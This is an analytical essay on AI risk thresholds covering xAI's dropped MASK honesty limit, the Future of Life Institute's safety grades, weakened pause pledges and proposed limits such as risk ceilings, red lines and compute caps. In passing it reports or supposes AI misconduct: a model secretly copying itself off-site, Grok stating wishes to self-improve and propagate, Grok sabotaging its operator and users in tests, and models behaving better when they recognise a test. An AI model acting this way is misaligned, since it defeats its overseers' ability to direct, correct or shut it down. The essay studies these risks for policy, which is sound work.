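Over 1,000 items, 49% means about 490 lies, and Grok would have failed at 500. The other 510 answers weren't all honest, because they include evasions and cases with no consistent belief. If there were more than 20 of these, Grok passed despite lying more often than it told the truth.

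The margin is also smaller than the test's uncertainty. If the 1,000 items are a random sample of the situations in which a model might lie, a score of 49% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 46% to 52%. And when Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automatic grading 86.4% of the time. At that rate, people would grade about 136 of the 1,000 items differently. Many of those differences would cancel out, but Grok 4.1 Thinking passed by only 10 items.

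MASK deliberately provokes lies, so this result does not mean that half of Grok's everyday answers were false. The bigger problem is that it is unclear how lying on MASK relates to loss of control.

xAI later defined loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Imagine a model that writes the false press statement whenever a client asks. It could fail MASK badly, yet its operators can direct it all too easily, and it may never resist being switched off. Now imagine a second model that refuses every request to lie and scores zero. One night, during a long coding task, it copies itself to a server outside the company. Nobody had asked it about the plan, so it had no need to lie. The first model fails xAI's criterion for loss of control, and the second passes with a perfect score.

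xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that when testers asked the model what it would do without any duties or constraints, it expressed desires to modify itself, increase its own intelligence and propagate itself. The answer doesn't show that the model would do these things. People worried about loss of control would still want to look into it, but it would be no reason to lower the model's score on a test of honesty.

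### Why xAI chose an honesty test

In its August 2025 framework, xAI called specific loss-of-control scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". Many of them assume that the model can also hack, for instance to copy itself across servers or prevent a shutdown, and xAI was already tracking that ability as part of its work on misuse. It planned to also measure the model's tendencies toward deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), because it reasoned that these might make any loss of control worse. It said it used public benchmarks for transparency and planned to add more thresholds.

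Measuring honesty makes some sense, because people supervise AI partly by asking it what it has done, and a model that lies about that is harder to supervise. xAI also admitted that realistic tests are difficult to build, because a model may behave differently when it recognises one. But MASK mostly tests whether a model will state a false fact when someone gives it a reason to, and doesn't test whether it conceals its own actions from its developer. Even if honesty were the right thing to measure, xAI gave no reason for setting the limit at one half.

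xAI exceeded the limit soon after publishing it. Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programming, had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, according to the blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. xAI released it anyway, on the grounds that it was less capable than Grok 4 in dangerous areas and that few people would use it as a general assistant. The post objects that the criterion contained no exception for a model's abilities or its intended use. It also questions why agentic coding should fall outside the risk of losing control. The Hugging Face attack has since strengthened that point.

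Because xAI had published a number, critics could see that 71.9% was more than 50%, and xAI had to explain itself. They couldn't have made that comparison with "adequate" or "very low".

### The numbers disappear

xAI's current framework, which took effect on 30 June 2026, no longer gives a limit for MASK, restricted questions or anything else (xAI, 2026). xAI promises to go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks "acceptable", and describes the final decision as partly "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

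Some of the changes are improvements. The old criteria applied only to release, while the new rule also covers development. xAI also now promises to estimate the probability and severity of each harm and to leave a safety margin, but readers can't check this margin without knowing the limit it is measured from.

xAI changed the honesty test as well:

| Model | Test | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|
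| Grok 4 | MASK | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | MASK | 71.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | MASK | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | Modified MASK | 27% |
| Grok 4.5 | MASK-Rectified | 0.67% |
| Grok 4.6 | MASK-Rectified | 1.90% |

The last two figures come from SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*. The "rectified" version no longer counts an answer as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. This is a reasonable correction, since an actor reading a script isn't deceiving anyone. The newer models may be more honest, but the new grading could also explain much of the fall. If so, the old limit was largely a limit on how readily Grok would play a role. It would also be useless on the new scale, where a model could lie 26 times as often as Grok 4.6 and still stay under the limit of one half.

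In the same document, SpaceXAI reports that Grok 4.6 is below the framework's "safety thresholds" for knowledge that could help someone make weapons, but the June framework doesn't state those thresholds. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on a virology troubleshooting test on which human experts scored 22% in xAI's earlier comparison, so readers might well want to know what the threshold is.

SpaceXAI also tests how well Grok can help build its successors. Given five hours to speed up its own software, an early version of Grok 4.6 tried 297 changes and proposed seven, three of which the company now uses. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have thresholds for this ability, but it isn't among the four main risk areas in xAI's framework: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation. The company released a newer model, Grok 4.7, in September (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon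 processing, safety upgrades*).

xAI already has a measure that would suit a limit on loss of control better than MASK did. For Grok 4.20, it built scenarios in which the model discovers that its operator is doing something terrible, such as deliberately flooding a village, and watched for sabotage that nobody had requested. Grok acted against xAI in 4% of the relevant scenarios and against users in 14%, compared with 12% and 23% for Grok 4. These tests are imperfect too. The scenarios are extreme, some people might approve of the sabotage, and Grok mentioned that it might be in a test in 9% of cases. But they record whether a model overrides the people in charge of it, which is much closer to what xAI means by loss of control. A maximum rate on that test would have been a better replacement for the MASK limit than "overall judgment".

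## The AI Safety Index: grading developers against their own aims

A company that expects to build AGI within a few years should have a plan for controlling it. Since 2024, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has checked whether developers have one and published the results as letter grades. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies. None scored above C+ overall or above D+ for existential safety, the category closest to the promise of safe AGI.

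### How a company gets its grade

Seven outside experts assigned the 2026 grades. They include Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, Yi Zeng, who heads a Beijing institute for AI safety, and Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. The other four are academics in machine learning or AI governance. The process has three steps:

1. The institute's staff gather evidence on 37 indicators in six categories: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Most of it comes from company policies, research papers, test results and press reports. Companies can add to it by answering a 35-question survey.
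2. Each reviewer reads the evidence in the categories they know best and gives every company a letter grade for each. They have a short description of what each letter means, but they decide for themselves how much each indicator matters.
3. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages the reviewers' grades in each category. The overall score is the average of the six categories.

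Existential safety therefore counts for only a sixth of the total. A company with an A in the other five categories and an F in existential safety would average 3.3, a B+, so a good overall grade wouldn't show that a company had any plan for controlling AGI.

### The grades since 2024

The first edition, in December 2024, graded six companies. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C, according to the United Nations University. Meta failed, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes the magazine IEEE Spectrum.

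| Company | Overall, Dec 2024 | Overall, Dec 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Existential safety, Dec 2025 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | D | D+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C+ | C | D | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C | C | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D+ | F | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D+ or lower | D | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | D- | D- | F | F |
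| xAI | D- | D | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | – | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | – | – | F | – | F |

In the July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind, as Hardin (2025) reported in *Google DeepMind falls behind OpenAI in latest safety review*. The December edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), found that, for the second edition in a row, no company had scored above D for existential safety.

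Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C in 2026 because its score went from 2.31 to 2.28, and the boundary is at 2.3. If all seven reviewers had graded every category, a one-step drop in about four of their 42 grades for OpenAI would account for the change. Two of the eight reviewers from December had also left the panel, and one new reviewer had joined. xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 is harder to explain by a few lower grades or a change of reviewers.

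### What the assessors wanted from a strategy

The existential safety category has four indicators: the company's strategy, its monitoring and control of models used in-house, its published safety research, and its support for outside researchers. For the strategy indicator, the institute looked for published plans covering three periods:

- **Before AGI.** The company should have a research plan that is "highly likely" to solve the main problems of alignment and control, and ways to detect a misaligned system and stop it escaping.
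- **The arrival of AGI.** It should have clear criteria for halting development or deployment, and a plan to build strong enough cyber defences before critically dangerous systems exist.
- **After AGI.** It should explain how it would stop insiders from using superintelligence to seize political power, and how people would share the benefits if AI caused mass unemployment.

The assessors also looked for a "quantitative safety plan", meaning numerical bounds on the risk that control or alignment fails. This is the closest thing in the index to a risk acceptance criterion. They found no such public plan from OpenAI or the other eight companies. The Future of Life Institute had found the same for all eight companies it assessed in December 2025.

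xAI's limit on dishonesty was still in force at the time, but the assessors were right not to count it, because it set no upper limit on the chance of losing control of Grok.

| Company | What the assessors recorded about its strategy in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | No explicit strategy, but regular research and planning; a weaker commitment to pause |
| OpenAI | No explicit strategy, but regular research and planning; $7.5 million for independent alignment research |
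| Google DeepMind | No explicit strategy, but a detailed research agenda from 2025; a weaker commitment to pause |
| Meta | No strategy, but it has started to engage and now lists loss of control as a risk |
| xAI | No strategy, and no sign of progress since some early efforts |
| Z.ai | No public strategy, though the company says it has an internal one |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral | No public strategy |

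Probably no company can meet all of this standard yet, because nobody has a research plan that is highly likely to solve alignment soon. The low grades therefore partly reflect the state of the science. But any of the nine companies could publish criteria for halting, or the largest chance of losing control that it would accept, without a scientific breakthrough.

The reviewers concluded that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy", and that these three scored above the rest only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. The institute counted 46 relevant publications from Anthropic between 2023 and May 2026, 40 from Google DeepMind and 28 from OpenAI. Meta had nine, Alibaba Cloud had four, and the others had none. The gap between a D+ and an F therefore comes mostly from research output, which may well make AI safer but doesn't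 show when a company would stop.

### The Chinese developers

Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek received lower grades because they have not published safety frameworks. Chinese companies make fewer voluntary promises than American ones, but the law requires them to label AI-generated content and report incidents. To allow for such legal differences, the institute gives reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules with the evidence. But no binding Chinese national rule yet covers catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and reviewers described leaving such risks to the government as "complete passivity".

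Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the 2026 survey. It said it logs all in-house use of its models, keeps the records for at least 30 days, and checks them for abnormal activity. That is more than xAI has disclosed about in-house use, but both companies got an F for existential safety. Z.ai and Mistral have also signed an international pledge, made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, to publish a safety framework, but neither has published one yet.

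### "Moving the goalposts"

In the 2026 edition, reviewers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of weakening or dropping earlier promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* quotes the panel's phrase for this, "moving the goalposts". These are the policy changes behind the charge:

| Company | Earlier promise | Later version |
|---|---|---|
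| Anthropic | Pause training or delay release whenever safeguards fall behind (2023) | Delay only under conditions that depend on competitors (February 2026) |
| OpenAI | Release only models rated "medium" or lower once safeguards are in place (2023) | Safeguards must be sufficient, but OpenAI may adjust them if a rival is less careful (April 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | It "would" put development or deployment on hold (2024), later softened to "may" | No commitment to pause (since September 2025) |
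| Meta | Stop development at the critical level, and don't release at the high level (February 2025) | "Develop with mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations" (April 2026) |

The charge is accurate for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Meta's change is especially clear because it removed the only firm instruction to stop in its framework. The charge is weaker against OpenAI, which loosened its rules mainly through the clause about rivals. Its old rule already let it release a dangerous model if safeguards brought the rating down to medium, and it still has its rule about halting development at the Critical level.

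OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made their changes before the December 2025 edition, in which the Future of Life Institute still credited both with a commitment to pause. The institute therefore interpreted OpenAI's April 2025 text as a promise in that edition and as a retreat in the 2026 edition.

All four companies still require safeguards of some kind, so Russell goes too far when he says, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's summary page, that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The problem is that each company decides which safeguards are sufficient, and three of the four may take a competitor's behaviour into account.

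In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive all said they would support a collective pause if others joined. The institute objects that these proposals don't specify what would start the pause, what would end it or who would decide, all of which the frameworks also leave out.

### Whether a higher grade means less risk

Meta's grade for its safety framework rose from D+ to C- after it removed the instruction to stop, and Anthropic's rose from C+ to B- after it made its promise to pause conditional. Reviewers praised Meta's "strong threat modeling" and the detail in Anthropic's framework. The higher grades may reflect real improvements, and a partial change of reviewers may also have affected them. But the results suggest that publishing a fuller framework can raise a company's grade by more than weakening its most important promise lowers it.

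Reviewers depend on documents because they have little other evidence. The institute admits that it can't verify companies' claims and must assume that official reports are truthful. It also says it is hard to distinguish a company with poor practices from one that merely discloses little. Reviewers would have to treat Z.ai's internal strategy the same way whether it was excellent or nearly empty.

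The grades also don't measure how dangerous a company's models are. Anthropic came first and Mistral last, but the assessors called Anthropic "arguably" the leading driver of the race to superintelligence. A careless company with a weak model may pose less risk of catastrophe than a fairly careful one with a model that can break into well-defended networks. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* sensibly recommends using the index as a guide to how companies govern themselves, rather than as a ranking of products.

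The institute campaigns against building superintelligence, so it isn't neutral. Two of the 37 indicators are whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban and whether it answered the institute's own survey. With equal weights, these two would make up about 3% of the overall score. They don't seem to have distorted the results much, since Z.ai's chief executive was the only company leader to sign the statement and Z.ai still got a D- overall.

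The choice of reviewers probably matters more. Axios points out that several of them, including Russell and David Krueger, have serious concerns about advanced AI. Those concerns don't necessarily make them biased, but experts dispute some of the judgements here. For example, one reviewer rejected interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, as a main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention". An interpretability researcher could answer that a company that detects a harmful goal can decide not to release the model. Readers can't tell how much such disagreements affected the averages, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

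The Future of Life Institute defends the index in a two-page summary, arguing that competition may reward profit over safety and that comparable public grades create "reputational pressure" in the other direction. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, and noted that more than half of them now take part. Participation is a modest sign of influence, though it doesn't show that anyone has changed a decision about a model. Rewarding companies for publishing their plans also makes sense, because outsiders can't hold a company to a plan they have never seen.

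Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that let anyone download their models. It said that its customers can add whatever safety controls they need, and that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. Openness does allow scrutiny, but it also lets criminals remove a model's controls as easily as customers can add them. Mistral's response also doesn't explain why it hasn't published the framework it promised.

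### Comparison with other assessments

SaferAI, a research nonprofit, rates only the safety frameworks that companies publish. It examines how a company identifies risks, sets measurable thresholds, reduces the risks and assigns responsibility for them. The two organisations agree on what a good framework should contain, but not independently, because the Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI. SaferAI also supplied evidence, although the institute's own panel does the scoring.

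Critics who examined a single company in depth reached some of the same conclusions as the index's reviewers. AI Lab Watch and the reviewers both want OpenAI to make its requirements more specific, and neither the GovAI researcher nor the reviewers can tell who at Google could block a release. Even these critics aren't fully independent of the index, because one of its reviewers, Robert Trager, also works at GovAI.

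METR's reviews of Anthropic differ most from the index, because METR examines the reasoning behind a particular conclusion and has seen private data. Anthropic received credit in the index for "solid evaluations" of its models' ability to do AI research, but METR found the reasoning on this subject in Anthropic's February report inadequate.

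## Limits on risk and on forbidden behaviour

The Future of Life Institute's assessors found that no company had published a numerical bound on the chance of losing control of AI. Several critics have proposed limits. Some would cap the probability of a disaster, while others would forbid certain behaviours or ban superintelligence until its builders meet specified conditions.

### A ceiling on the chance of extinction

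In an interview published as *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Stuart Russell, one of the index's reviewers, starts by supposing that a one-in-ten-million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year is acceptable. For extinction, he thinks the limit should be "one in 100 million [to] one in a billion". He doesn't repeat "per year" for extinction, but Shortform's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), a summary of a podcast interview with him, treats the limit as annual.

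Russell concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow", which implies a present risk of about one in 1,000 a year. The same article cites much higher estimates from company leaders, such as 25% from Dario Amodei and 10% from Google's Sundar Pichai, but these have no time period. A 10% chance spread over a century is roughly one in 1,000 a year, which fits Russell's multiple. The same 10% chance spread over a decade would put AI ten times further above his ceiling.

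The looser end of Russell's range matches a target proposed for nuclear power, which makes the ceiling less extreme than it sounds. According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis, proposed a design target of 10⁻⁸ deaths per person per year, or one in 100 million. The figures are comparable because, if extinction would kill everyone, its yearly chance is also each person's yearly risk of dying from it.

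Limits on accidents that kill many people at once can be stricter still, but they vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite Swiss rules for tunnels and fixed installations under which a one-in-a-billion yearly chance of killing 1,000 people is unacceptable. Under British rules for transporting dangerous substances, a one-in-a-million chance of the same death toll is acceptable. A regulator who wanted to adopt another industry's limit would therefore have to choose between very different ones.

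Someone would also have to divide the ceiling among developers. If ten companies equally shared a ceiling of one in 100 million, each would get one in a billion. Russell wants governments to make such choices. NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World* quotes him urging them to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence".

### The Compton constant

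Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's chair, wants companies to calculate the chance that people will lose control of a superintelligence. He calls this probability the "Compton constant", after the physicist Arthur Compton, who reportedly estimated the odds that the first atomic test would set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere. Tegmark says it isn't enough for companies to say "we feel good about it" (PC Gamer, *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*).

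Even Compton's figure is in doubt. The Guardian article *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, in a copy stored by News Sniffer, puts it at slightly less than one in three million. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Tegmark and three of his students, puts it at less than three in 100,000, a bound about 90 times higher, and calls the story apocryphal.

Tegmark and his students tried to estimate how often oversight would fail. They studied a plan in which a trusted weak AI helps align a stronger one, which then helps align one stronger still. They had models play four games in which a "guard" tried to oversee an opponent trying to get past it. They rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 10 points in 11 games.

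The researchers estimated that a guard overseeing an AI 400 points ahead of it in general ability would succeed 9.4% of the time in a war game and 51.7% in a debate. The debate result is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by picking sides at random. PC Gamer reports that Tegmark found a 90% chance of a threat to humanity. That figure may come from the war game, which had the worst result of the four games, a 90.6% failure rate. The researchers say their games are simplified, and the models deceived one another because they were instructed to. The figures are therefore better evidence about this method of oversight than about the chance of extinction.

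Their formula for repeated risks is more useful. Suppose people have to pass a test of oversight at regular intervals, and any failure means losing control for good. If each test has a probability p of failure, the chance of still being in control after n tests is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If developers run one test a year and each test carries a 10% risk of losing control, the chance of keeping control drops below half in the seventh year. At a 1% risk, it drops below half in the 69th year. A limit on the Compton constant would therefore also have to cover how often developers take the risk.

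### Three million trials without a failure

The simplest way to show that a failure is rare is to try many times to produce it. Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of independent trials. The chance of a clean record in n trials is again (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is lower than the value of p that would make a clean record only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

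Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure. If the model fails once, the testers need about 4.7 million trials in total. Nobody could test Russell's ceiling this way, because each trial would be a year of living with AI and testers would need at least 300 million years.

Software engineers faced this problem in aviation. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that no practical amount of testing could show that software met a limit like the one-in-a-billion rule for airliners. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year. They pointed out that if a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has only about an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing.

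AI developers have an advantage because they can test thousands of copies of a model at once. With 10,000 copies, three million one-hour trials would take less than two weeks. It is harder to make the trials represent the conditions in which the model will be used.

A million rewordings of one hacking exercise may provide little more evidence than a single trial, because a model that behaves well in the first will probably behave well in the rest. Testers may also miss whole kinds of situation. Suppose 1% of the situations a model meets in use are unlike anything in its tests, such as having real control of a power grid, and it fails in one in 1,000 of them. Its overall failure rate is then at least one in 100,000, ten times the limit, even if it passed all three million trials. Attackers make this worse by looking for such situations. A model that can recognise a test may also behave better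 in the trials than elsewhere.

The count starts again with each new model, because the formula applies to one fixed system. Suppose a model never escapes from its sandbox in three million attempts because it isn't good enough at hacking. A successor that is better at hacking may escape on the first day. Testers could carry over some confidence if they had separate evidence that the two models were alike in the ways that mattered.

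### Building an estimate from its parts

Engineers who can't test for a rare disaster directly often break it into steps that they can measure. Suppose a disaster requires three safeguards to fail, and each fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is one in a million, and testers could support that estimate with a few hundred trials of each safeguard. But if a model that gets past one safeguard can get past the other two in the same way, the chance is closer to one in 100.

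*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) applies Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that link causes and effects by probabilities, to this kind of problem. They can represent several failures with a shared cause, but someone still has to supply the probabilities.

Koessler and colleagues recommend working back from a limit on risk to a capability threshold. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, have tried to do this for several companies at once. For each way of causing harm through misuse, they calculate:

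expected yearly harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

The harm that AI adds is the expected damage with it minus the expected damage without it. Suppose that, without AI, criminals attack hospital networks 10,000 times a year, 1% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected damage is $100 million a year. If society would tolerate no more than another $50 million, the capability threshold is the point at which a model could raise the success rate to 1.5%. Anterola and colleagues also adjust for how the developer releases the model, because people who download a model can remove its safeguards.

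The method works better for some risks than for others. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues could draw on damage estimates and on tests in which AI agents attacked a simulated company network, but they describe their inputs as their own assumptions, chosen for illustration. They put worldwide damage from cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, but the plausible range runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A model that raised the total by 0.2% would add $1 billion of damage a year, which is too little to detect in figures that rough.

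They found too little evidence to propose any limit for biological weapons. For automated AI research, they base the limit on the speed of AI progress instead of expected harm, as Anthropic does in its own threshold.

To stop companies from producing conveniently low risk estimates, Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about each step of an attack, so that nobody can easily steer the total. For a biological weapon, one assessor might estimate the chance of acquiring the pathogen and another the chance of releasing it. In a later account of an expert discussion, Koessler and colleagues report that several participants still found it hard to translate between limits on risk and levels of capability.

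### Red lines

Some critics would forbid certain things outright rather than rely on probabilities. In September 2025, campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations. They want governments to agree on international "do-not-cross" limits by the end of 2026 (*Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement*, 2025). More than 300 prominent people have signed, including Russell, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton.

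The organisers give examples of possible red lines but don't endorse any particular one. Governments might prohibit:

- AI systems that copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation
- systems that people can't immediately shut down if they lose control
- giving an AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons
- systems that deceive people into thinking they are talking to a human

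A red line sets the permitted amount of a behaviour at zero, but regulators would still have to decide how much evidence of compliance is enough, because no finite set of tests can show that a model will never do something. Some of the example red lines also need a threshold. One would prohibit persuasion that exceeds the level of human experts and manipulates "large populations", so someone would have to decide how many people count as a large population.

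Russell has argued that developers should have to prove in advance that their systems won't cross such lines. Nobody can yet do this by inspecting a large model, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that engineers can't interpret well enough. A proof about the equipment around the model is more realistic. For example, if a model's weights take up a terabyte and the data centre's hardware lets out no more than a gigabyte a day, sending out a complete copy would take about 1,000 days, however capable the model was. An inspector could check that limit, although the limit wouldn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk.

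A limit on how much data a model can send out could stop it from copying itself, but not from helping someone make a weapon, because the dangerous answer might fit on one page. A mathematical proof that a model would never give such help would also need an exact definition of "help". Governments could therefore enforce a ban on self-copying more easily than a ban on dangerous advice, even if both harms were equally serious.

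The campaign's organisers propose a treaty, national regulators who can license systems and punish violations, and an international body to verify compliance. They point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles. The convention shows that rival states can agree to inspections. But checking a model for a forbidden ability would be harder than weighing a stockpile of chemicals, because the model might conceal the ability during tests.

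The organisers cite OpenAI's rule about halting development at the Critical level as an example of a red line already in use. But GPT-6 Astra crossed that line, and OpenAI released the model after meeting conditions the company had set itself.

### Scientific consensus and public support

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would end only once there was both "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers would build it safely and keep it under control. More than 71,000 people had signed the statement by July 2026.

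Regulators would first need to know what the ban covered. The statement's website describes superintelligence as significantly outperforming all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. The press release, which Hardin reproduces in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), refers only to "most" such tasks. The press release's definition would cover a system that beat everyone at two-thirds of these tasks, but the website's would not.

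Measuring scientific consensus requires choosing the scientists, the question and the size of the majority. A rule could require 90% of a panel with no financial ties to AI companies to judge the risk of losing control to be below a published limit. The choice of panel could decide the result. Tegmark and his students note that one pioneer of the field, Geoffrey Hinton, thinks loss of control is the default outcome, while another, Yann LeCun, thinks the chance is negligible.

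A vote among scientists would also mean little unless they had good evidence to judge. Doctors agree that a vaccine is safe because they have seen trial results. Scientists asked to approve a superintelligence would need comparable evidence, so this condition depends on solving the testing problems above.

Public support is easier to measure, but the existing polls show only whether people support the ban, not what would persuade them to lift it. Hardin reports that 64% of Americans in one poll thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. In a poll published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 69% backed a prohibition until both of the statement's conditions are met, and 9% opposed it.

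Campaigners can also read too much into such polls. Only 5% of respondents in Hardin's poll supported the status quo of unregulated development, and Tegmark concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But the other 95% presumably include undecided people and people who would accept a race under ordinary regulation.

A fairer test of consent would be to ask the public about a specific system after showing them the evidence on its risks and benefits. Whoever designed the test would also have to decide whose consent counts, because a majority of Americans can't accept a risk of extinction on behalf of everyone else.

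### Caps on computing power

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, would limit computation, which is relatively easy to count. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence in one system. He wants "hard caps" on the computation used to train an AI, to limit how powerful it becomes, and on the computation used to run it, to limit how fast it operates.

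Governments would enforce the caps by law and through security features built into AI chips, which only a few companies make. Aguirre would also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties, so a victim wouldn't have to prove negligence. Developers of more limited systems could get protection from that liability.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out how such a cap could work. The institute considers superintelligence likely to cause extinction if developers build it with current methods. The draft agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

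The agreement would also ban groups of more than 16 top AI chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s, which are widely used chips, would take roughly four years to reach the 10²⁴ limit running at half their maximum speed. So a secret project would need many more chips, which would be harder to hide.

The limit would be strict, at about a quarter of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and that their agreement would mean giving up some benefits of AI. They prefer a low limit because setting it too high could be an irreversible mistake.

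The amount of computation used in training is only a rough guide to danger, and it becomes less reliable as training methods improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, then after three years a training run at the limit would achieve as much as one 27 times larger does today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms. This research is much harder to police than a large data centre, because some of it needs little more than a few people and a whiteboard.

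| Proposal | Harm | Measure | Limit | Evidence | Checker | If the limit is exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's ceiling | Extinction | Chance per year | One in 100 million to one in a billion | A risk estimate | Governments | The system isn't allowed |
| Tegmark's Compton constant | Loss of control | Chance of losing control | Open | A calculation by each company | Open | Political pressure for regulation |
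| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Several, such as uncontrolled self-copying | Whether a forbidden use or behaviour occurs | Zero | Safety audits | National regulators and an international body | Penalties |
| Statement on Superintelligence | From loss of freedom to extinction | Scientific and public opinion | "Broad" and "strong" | Open | Open | The ban continues |
| Scher and colleagues' agreement | Mainly extinction | Calculations used in training | 10²⁴ | Chip tracking and inspections | The countries in the agreement | The training run is illegal |

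Of the five criteria, the computing cap is the most complete but the least directly related to the harm. Russell's ceiling addresses the harm directly, but nobody knows how to check whether a system meets it.

### Khlaaf's critique and the burden of proof

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that AI companies now use claims about "capabilities" in place of proper limits on risk. In established safety engineering, society first decides how much risk to tolerate, and engineers then show that a system stays within that limit. Starr thought that technologists in a democracy should only measure risk, but AI developers now also decide how much is acceptable.

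Two developers have set thresholds based on what a model can do, without specifying how likely a disaster is allowed to be. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found that Anthropic's policy at the time expressed its boundary of acceptable risk as a set of capability thresholds. The developer Magic has a critical threshold for a model that is "effective at real-world cyberoffense operations", according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*.

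Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with safety integrity levels, a scale that engineers use for protective equipment such as emergency shut-off systems. At the lowest level, the equipment may fail 1% to 10% of the times it is needed, and at the highest, no more than 0.01%. GPT-6 Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the cybersecurity requests in OpenAI's test, which would put it at the lowest level. The comparison is loose, since the requests were written to trick the model and OpenAI has other safeguards for when refusals fail. But the scale is an example of how developers could publish a limit for a safeguard.

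They also argue that nobody can certify a general-purpose model as safe in the abstract, just as no regulator certifies a "generic" vehicle for every possible use. This is a strong argument for setting separate limits on, for example, a medical assistant and a system that selects military targets. It is less useful for a model that escapes its developer's test environment before anyone has chosen a use for it.

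Neither Khlaaf nor Russell would let companies decide how much risk is acceptable, but they disagree about which risks matter. Khlaaf and Myers West call existential risks "speculative" and say that companies use them, along with talk of an arms race with China, to justify lower standards. Russell's ceiling applies to the risk of extinction. A government could set limits both on that risk and on harm from errors in medical or military systems, although it would have far better data on the errors.

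The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, gives their reply in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). It accepts that limits on risk have the most direct link to harm, but says risk can't yet be estimated reliably because there is little historical data, AI may fail in new ways, and its effects depend on how society uses it. The Forum calls capability thresholds an "effective compromise" for now.

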